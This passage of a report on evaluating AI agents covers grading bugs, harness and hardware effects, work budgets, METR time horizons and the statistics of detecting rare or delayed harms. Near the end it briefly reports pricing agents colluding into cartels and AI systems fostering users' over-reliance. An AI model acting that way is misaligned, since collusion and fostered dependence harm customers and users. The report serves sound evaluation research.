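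The third error affected the trajectories. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by running the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but its record showed the complete reference solution. Anyone using these records to diagnose a failure could have credited the agent with steps it never took.

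On τ²-bench, Liu tested the command that regrades saved episodes with newer grading code.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Sierra corrected the grading code and announced it | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | Sierra changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, without a warning about comparability | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models switched order |
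| Telecom | A bug removed the simulated customer's tools when the command regraded four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking update was an improvement, but comparing one model's old score with another's new one would still be misleading. In the telecom case, the command printed warnings about individual steps but then returned a score without any sign of a problem.

Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. The team now marks the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that aren't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, warns that nested records inflated some costs, and tells users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories. By November 3, the team hadn't recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. Sierra's maintainers hadn't replied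 to Liu's τ²-bench report, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

The data come from two leaderboards, and each model's HAL result is based on only one or two runs, so the overall shift is much better established than any small gap in the table. When Liu replayed Generalist episodes that HAL had graded, the new verdict matched the old one in 84% of cases. Almost all the mismatches were recorded passes that failed on replay, so the corrected accuracy is probably a little low. Regrading by the original rule also doesn't fix the known defects in about half of the 50 airline tasks. The harnesses have different step limits, and the Generalist has to open a file to read the airline's policy, while Tool-Calling includes it in the prompt.

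### Measured effects of hardware, harness and version

Scores vary between runs even when evaluators change nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they selected. To attribute a score difference to a test condition, evaluators therefore need to compare it with the difference they get from rerunning the test unchanged.

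Hardware limits can change scores by a similar amount. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests in which one Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's container (the isolated environment where the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. Removing the limit raised the pass rate by 6 percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%.

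As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the pass rate didn't change significantly because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. Some models try such methods first and others write code that needs less memory, so a memory limit can affect models differently.

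On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match the configurations. That threshold seems reasonable as a minimum, but Anthropic's own 6-point result shows that configuration differences can also produce larger leads.

Less obvious conditions can matter too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes model providers that cut off responses early or return errors. It also cites a report from the developer MiniMax that using its own programming interface instead of a standard one changed its τ-bench score by 23 points. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service unprompted. The username was "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path, and the evaluators couldn't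 tell whether this had influenced the agents. This anecdote doesn't include a measured effect on scores.

Estimates of harness effects vary widely. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In pharmacology, *TxBench-PP* (2026) found that a harness called Pi beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with the same Claude models, about the same as the gain from upgrading Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

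In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly capable. They cite SWE-Bench Pro results in which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one harness, while changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Some of their other examples come from companies' own reports.

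The best-controlled evidence shows a smaller effect from the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness changed the pass/fail result on 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model changed the result on 26%. No harness led consistently, but the choice of harness mattered for particular models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that reached a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

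Large harness effects seem to come mainly from a poor fit between the harness and the model or benchmark. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for nine models, but a gap of 39.2 points for a Qwen model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. But Liu and Han report that one harness in that comparison scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Including one badly connected harness can make harnesses look more important than models.

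How a harness manages memory can also affect scores a great deal. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a very small context window. When the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43. Some harnesses also have defects. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that several started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, causing errors and repeated retries that could look like the agent's own mistakes.

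The choice of harness often affects token use more than it affects the pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between three harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed roughly fortyfold.

A new benchmark version can change scores as much as a new harness. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May, the score for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. Of the 28 repaired tasks, eight had resource limits too tight for at least one valid approach, and nine relied on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark's release.

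### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can correct for few of these conditions because authors rarely report them all. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on their disclosure of each of five subjects: the exact benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The mean score was 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older benchmarks that compare an answer or a piece of code with a fixed standard.

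None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the model or gave an identifier for the exact software environment. The harness question applied only to the agent papers, but it doesn't explain their lower mean, which would be 0.36 without that question.

This was a small pilot, and one person scored each paper once. Some scoring choices look inconsistent. For example, MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full credit for cost because its paper reported training compute, but SWE-bench got none even though its paper did too. Without the cost and harness questions, the means would be 0.48 and 0.71, so the gap doesn't depend on how cost was scored. The scores cover the papers that introduced these benchmarks, and later reports of results may disclose more or less. A low score doesn't mean the experiment was careless.

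### One fixed harness or each model in its best

Evaluators can keep harness differences from biasing a comparison of models by running every model in the same harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow instead of on different aircraft. They limit the proposal to comparisons of models, since developers of finished products should be free to design their own harnesses.

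In the formula, a shared harness makes *c*₁ equal to *c*₂. But if the harness helps some models more than others, the result holds only for that harness. As an example, the table shows how many of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks two models passed, averaged over two runs.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 20.5 | 25 |
| OpenCode | 27 | 22.5 |

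Evaluators would report a tie, a lead for HY4-Preview or an equally large lead for DeepSeek, depending on which harness they used. Some of this variation may be chance because there are so few tasks. Still, anyone who publishes results from only one harness should limit the conclusion to that harness.

The alternative is to run each model in the harness that suits it best, often its developer's own product. In the table, DeepSeek would then lead by 27 to 25. This comparison is useful to a buyer who wants to know which complete agent does more. The buyer gets the harness along with the model, so the harness's effect is part of the true gap, not a bias.

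Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Picking the harness with the highest score also rewards luck, and developers who try more harnesses get more chances to be lucky. Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing each harness on tasks that don't count toward the final score and giving every developer the same number of attempts.

In some cases the two methods agree. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ranked three models in the same order whether they ran in a shared harness, their developers' own harnesses or an open-source one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product outperformed METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Evaluators can't be sure of this agreement without testing for it, so Zhang and colleagues' paper on harness disclosure recommends either a fixed harness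 or a grid in which every model runs in several harnesses. With three harnesses and one rerun of each, the grid takes six runs per model instead of one.

The grid is the best way to support a claim about models if the evaluators can afford it, and a single disclosed harness is a reasonable substitute. The refund shop should instead test each agent in the harness the shop would deploy, while keeping the cases, hardware and grader the same.

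Using the same harness doesn't equalize conditions that depend on the agent's behavior. All nine models in HAL's Generalist comparison shared a harness, but grading every episode raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 8 points and o4-mini's by 20, which narrowed the gap between them from 34 points to 22. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of episodes graded for each agent.

### The conditions to publish

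*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require the model, the harness version, an environment identifier and the dataset version. The errors on HAL and τ²-bench are reasons to report the grader's version and the share of results graded as well. The hardware and rerun experiments are reasons to report resource limits and the variation between runs. A report that compares costs must also count each model call only once. A list adequate for comparing scores needs at least six entries.

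| Condition | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings and date of the run |
| Harness | Name and version, with any changes to its prompts or tools |
| Environment | An identifier that fixes the exact software, network access, and the guaranteed and maximum computing resources |
| Work budget | Every limit on steps, tokens, money and time |
| Grading | Versions of the tasks and grader, and the share of each agent's episodes that the grader scored |
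| Repetition | Number of runs, how the evaluators combined them, and how much the scores varied |

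## Setting how long the agent may work

The refund desk's harness stops an agent after 30 steps. If the agent is still checking an order at that point, the shop records a fail, just as it does for an agent that refunds the wrong customer at step 12. Statisticians would call the interrupted episode censored, because the engineers know that the agent hadn't finished after 30 steps, but not when, or whether, it would have.

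### How a limit enters the score

Suppose the engineers remove the limit and run two agents on ten cases. The table shows the step at which each agent settles each case correctly.

| Agent | Steps needed in each of the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Quick agent | 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18, 24, never, never, never |
| Thorough agent | 16, 19, 22, 25, 28, 34, 38, 45, 52, never |

The engineers can now work out the pass rate under any limit by counting the cases that each agent settled in time.

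| Step limit | Quick agent | Thorough agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 30 | 70% | 50% |
| 40 | 70% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 90% |

The quick agent leads by 20 points at 30 steps and trails by 20 points at 60. An organization that published only the 30-step result would give readers no sign of this reversal.

A success-by-budget curve plots the pass rate against the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), define it through κᵢ, the budget at which episode *i* first succeeds. For *N* pass/fail episodes, the curve is

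*S*(*b*) = (number of episodes with κᵢ ≤ *b*) / *N*

Readers can look up the score at their own budget and see at which budgets a different agent takes the lead. They can also see whether the pass rate was still rising when the evaluation stopped. If it was, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

Evaluators can set one generous limit, log when each success occurs, and calculate the results for every smaller limit without running the agent again. This works less well if the agent paces itself. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents have ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens, and can check at any time how much of each remains. An agent given only two hours might choose a simpler plan and score higher than a ten-hour agent would after its first two hours.

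Agents worked fast but gained less from extra time than human experts did on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

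Those agents are now far out of date. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks, scored as pass or fail, in its current task suite. Claude Opus 4.5 always passed one of them, and its success rates on the other four ranged from 0% to 50%, according to METR. Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the remaining one in 86% of runs. These results don't compare agents and people at equal time limits, so they can't show whether the curves still cross, but they make it unsafe to assume that people still win if they have a full day.

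### When a time-out should count as a failure

A time-out counts as a failure if the limit is part of the claim. If the shop will run its agent with a 30-step limit, a case that needs 34 steps will leave a customer without a refund. But if the claim is about what the agent can do, a time-out doesn't show whether the agent could have finished with more steps, so the evaluators should raise the limit or report unfinished episodes separately.

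Suppose the quick agent's three failures all ended before step 30 with a wrong refund. Its success rate would then be 70% even without a step limit. By step 30, the thorough agent had passed five episodes and not finished the other five, so its success rate without a limit could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Evaluators shouldn't drop the unfinished episodes, because that would give the thorough agent a perfect score. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 requests from users of a scientific AI service. In 224 of the 1,602 runs, the model filled its context window before finishing, and none of those runs satisfied a majority of the three model judges. Two models ran out of context in more than half their runs, while two others always finished. Dropping the unfinished runs would have raised the scores of some of the weakest models.

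Small context windows don't seem to explain why runs broke off, since two models with identical windows of about a million tokens broke off in 0% and 52.8% of their runs. The judges often noted that the second model was making unproductive tool calls, and 26% of its calls returned errors, so its time-outs look like genuine failures.

Frequent time-outs also don't prove that a limit is too low. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but much larger token budgets barely raised its success rate.

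The unit of the limit matters too. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports that raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. One reason is that a model usually rereads the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 120,000 tokens over 15 steps but 465,000 over 30. Much of that rereading is cheap, though, and *Agent in a Bottle* counts stored input tokens at a tenth of the rate for new ones. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how busy the provider's servers are, and a dollar limit allows a different amount of work whenever prices change. It seems best to limit the resource the agent's owner will run short of and to log the others.

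### What larger token budgets have shown

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per episode. The harness summarized old material when the context grew long, and agents could submit up to 999 answers. The table compares the results with those at a typical published budget. The last column puts each gain on a common scale, on the assumption that the pass rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

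| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
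| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both coding benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. For Terminal-Bench, this is largely because they raised the budget by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

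These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. An episode counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the episodes the software told the agent whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for an agent trying to break into a computer, because it can see whether it got in, but someone with a difficult medical question has no such signal.

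Larger budgets have had especially strong effects in cybersecurity. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. One of the two simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

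A low limit may also hide progress. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the fitted trend in task length over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

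AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some measurements. Without it, AISI says, agents would pass so many tasks that nobody could calculate the task length at which they start to fail. The limit keeps the test hard enough to compare models, but the figures understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

Letting an agent do more work doesn't always raise its score. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents whose task was to train other models. Extra tokens raised scores on easier benchmarks but soon stopped helping on harder ones, because the agents kept refining the strategy they had started with.

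More work sometimes makes an answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues scored the last submission on HealthBench instead of the best one and found that models without feedback often replaced a good answer with a poorer one. They cite two 2025 studies, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, in which longer trajectories hurt performance. The curve *S*(*b*) can't show such a decline, because an episode that has succeeded once counts as a success at every larger budget. Evaluators who want to detect it should score the answer the agent would have submitted at each budget.

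Brueckner and colleagues found that runs with more turns tended to score lower for seven of their nine models. This is weaker evidence that extra turns lower scores, since harder requests also take more turns.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to express an agent's ability as a length of time. METR calculates it in four steps.

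1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.
2. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records whether each attempt passed.
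3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

For a task of length *t*, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. The curve is so shallow that it predicts 60% success on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

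A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

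The horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so they are closer to a new contractor's times than to those of an employee who knows the code. Automatic graders score the work, and a separate METR study found that project maintainers can reject work that passes such graders.

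### Current estimates and their uncertainty

The figures for the first four models below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR's March estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
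| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen at the top because METR had few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

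METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

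With so few long tasks, the estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that its software had included by mistake. The penalty had made the curves too shallow, which raised recent models' 50% horizons. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and a shallower curve crosses later. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and had less effect on older models' 50% horizons.

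METR then tried other reasonable changes to its analysis of Opus 4.6. Counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record, because a few failures on these trivial tasks had been flattening the whole curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also estimated, very tentatively, that correcting for errors in the human times would lower the estimate by 25% to 40%.

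Another correction instead raises time horizons. METR leaves out people's failed attempts on the grounds that the failures often had irrelevant causes. But a person who gives up after six hours is also a censored observation, because the task would have taken that person more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

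Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human task times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's original suite and 131 days with the January 2026 suite. AISI's trend became steeper with a larger token budget, so a doubling time also needs to be reported with the agents' work budget. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

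### What the critics dispute

Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially but question what each doubling means. They refitted METR's data without assuming that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time they take humans. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the version of METR's method they compared it with.

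The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the broader objection that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, a chart of scores can't show whether AI progress is speeding up. METR's measure partly avoids this problem because hours of human work have a meaning outside the benchmark. One model's horizon can meaningfully be twice another's, but it doesn't follow that the first model is twice as capable or that the next doubling will take the same effort.

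Other critics object to the 50% threshold. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that 50% success is very useful if a person checks each result, but disastrous if the work goes straight to customers. METR agrees that some work needs success rates above 98%. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with defects in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. This requirement is demanding, given the defect rates auditors have found in coding benchmarks.

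METR concedes in its note that people often overstate the precision of the measurements. It defends the long-run trend as the main result and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. That seems the right way to use the figures in the table. They clearly separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap by almost seven hours. The two Opus estimates share some of their errors, so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests.

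### Why a ranking on short tasks may not hold on long ones

The ranking of two agents can reverse as tasks get longer if one agent's success rate falls faster than the other's. For example, one agent might have a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a steep curve (*β* = 1.2), while the other has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a shallow curve (*β* = 0.5).

| Task length | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
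| 10 minutes | 95% | 83% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 59% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 41% |

The curves cross at about 73 minutes. A benchmark of ten-minute tasks would rank the first agent well ahead, and a buyer with day-long projects who relied on that ranking would choose the wrong agent.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for such reversals directly. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of the time a human would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed episodes. Some models' rankings changed by several places between the medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes) and the longest ones.

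The effect of task length depended on the type of work. On a measure that gives partial credit, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A ranking on long tasks could therefore change with the mix of subjects. The task lengths are estimates, which Khanal and colleagues checked against their own working times on a sample of tasks. With ten models and three attempts per task, some changes in rank between closely matched models may be due to chance.

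METR's data give less support for reversals. When METR fitted one common slope to all models instead of a separate slope for each, the curves predicted held-out results better. Curves with a common slope never cross, so the models rank in the same order at every task length. Real agents' slopes could still differ, because METR's suite may have too few long tasks to measure the differences. The evidence justifies testing agents on tasks as long as the intended work, but it isn't strong enough to predict which agent will fall behind.

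A fixed work budget can also create a reversal. AISI fitted a relationship between human time and the fewest tokens any agent needed on cyber and software tasks, and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If every task has the same token limit, an agent that uses many tokens may finish all the short tasks but run out on the long ones. Evaluators who compare agents across task lengths should therefore raise the limit as tasks get longer and report the share of unfinished episodes at each length.

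## Working out which harms an evaluation can detect

A higher step limit gives the refund agent more chances to settle a case, but the engineers still won't see a refund that comes back three days after they read the database. To work out which harms their evaluation could have caught, they need to consider how and when each harm would become visible.

### Six ways a harm can become visible

| How the harm shows | Example at the refund desk | Cheapest design that would reveal it |
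|---|---|---|
| At once | The agent refunds the wrong customer | One ordinary graded run of the case |
| At once, but only if someone looks | It merges two customers' accounts | A wider check of the saved databases |
| By accumulation past a threshold | It adds small goodwill credits to refunds until the monthly budget runs out | The average credit per case, multiplied by the expected number of cases |
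| After a delay | It pays a closed card account, and the money comes back three days later | A simulated payment processor, with a clock the engineers can move forward |
| In rare runs | It occasionally sends one customer's address to another | Many short runs, mostly on cases with two similar customers |
| Only across many users or agents | It approves any claim that contains a certain phrase, and customers tell one another | One simulation that many customers or agents share |

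Doctors classify side effects in a similar way. The scheme in *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* has separate categories for predictable reactions that depend on the dose, unpredictable reactions such as a severe penicillin allergy, cumulative reactions, delayed reactions, and those that begin when treatment stops.

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, focuses on harms that are easy to overlook. Its hazards include allergies and medication interactions, and recognizing each one requires combining two facts that are harmless separately. In such a task, a peanut dish might look fine on the menu page but be dangerous because of an allergy noted on another page. The grader determines the outcome from logs, without a model judge. Every task also has a harmless version, so an agent can't do well on both by refusing every order.

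Accumulating harms are easy to miss because each step looks acceptable. A 2026 paper on users' well-being, also titled *Position*, argues that single-session tests under-detect harms such as over-reliance and entrenched beliefs. Families of people harmed by AI systems described weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These reports suggest that grading one reply at a time would miss the harm, though they don't show how common it is. Multiplying a short measurement, as in the table, works for goodwill credits because they add up steadily. It would be less reliable for a user's growing dependence, which may speed up or level off.

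One task can cause delayed harm to another. In an example from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an agent has set up graphics software that depends on a particular driver, and later plans to update the driver to train a model. The update would break the graphics software, but a grader that checked only the training task would miss this.

Some harms can't occur in a test with one agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to. The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena also needed several agents in the same market.

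### The chance of seeing a harm at least once

A harm can be both rare and delayed, and the grader may overlook it even when it is visible. Let *p* be the chance that a run causes the harm. Let *F* be the chance that the harm, once caused, shows within the observation window, and *s* the chance that the grader notices it once it shows. One run then reveals the harm with probability *pFs*, and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − *pFs*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them fail to reveal it with probability (1 − *pFs*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

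1 − (1 − *pFs*)^*n*

Suppose that one run in 100 causes the harm and the grader never misses a visible one.

| Runs, *n* | Share of harms that show in time, *F* | Chance of seeing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Any number | 0 | 0% |

If only a tenth of the harms show within the window, the engineers need ten times as many runs to detect the same number. A grader that notices only a tenth of visible harms has the same effect, but this is usually easier to fix because the engineers can regrade saved runs. If either fraction (*F* or *s*) is zero, the evaluation won't detect any harms, however many runs the engineers add.

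When each simulated day costs money, evaluators have to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. The next table compares two ways to divide 300 simulated days into runs. It assumes that the agent has a 5% chance of causing the harm at the start of each run and that the grader always notices it.

| When the harm shows | 100 runs of 3 days | 10 runs of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 99% | 40% |
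| At a random time within 30 days | 39% | 40% |
| On day 10 | 0% | 40% |

Short runs are much better for detecting harms that show immediately, but they can't reveal a harm that always takes ten days to appear. Evaluators who don't know the delay should use both short and long runs. The European Medicines Agency takes this approach in *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. The agency expects about 1,500 people to receive the drug in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Most side effects first occur within a few months, but regulators were concerned that some serious ones might appear only after six months.

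The assumption of independence fails if the engineers keep repeating the same case. For example, the harm might happen every time in one case out of 100 and never in the others. The engineers would then have a 63% chance of seeing it if they drew 100 cases at random from a large pool, but only a 1% chance if they drew one case and ran it 100 times.

Graders' mistakes can also be correlated. One grader might miss half of all harms at random, while another always catches half the kinds of harm and never catches the rest. Both have an average *s* of 0.5, but more runs help the second grader only with the kinds it can catch.

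Epidemiologists face similar problems when they try to show that a population is free of an infection. Simple calculations assume a perfect test, equal risk for everyone and an equal chance of testing each individual. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that these assumptions usually fail, but that when risk is unequal, testing high-risk individuals first makes surveillance more effective. The refund shop could likewise test mostly cases with closed cards or similar customer names. It would be more likely to find a harm, but it couldn't use the harm rate in those cases to estimate the rate in ordinary ones.

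### What a clean result rules out

If the engineers see no harm in *n* runs, they can calculate how common it might still be. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time, so (1 − *pFs*)^*n* = 0.05. Solving for *pFs* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit is about 1%, but that limit is for *pFs*, the rate of harms the evaluation would detect. The engineers have to divide it by *F* and *s* to get the limit for *p*. If *F* is 0.1 and *s* is 1, the harm could still occur in up to 10% of runs. If the grader also misses half of the visible harms, it could occur in up to 20%.

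*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, asks of any report of zero events how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question is about *s*, and the second is about *n* and *F*. A report that an agent caused no harm in 300 runs is hard to interpret without both answers. For example, the text search in Rahman and colleagues' audit missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so its *s* was about 0.23. Even with *F* at 1, 300 runs without an alarm from that search would be consistent with harm in about 4% of runs.

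The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. If only 30 of the 300 runs involve a closed card, the upper limit for those cases is about 10%, even with a perfect grader and a long enough window.

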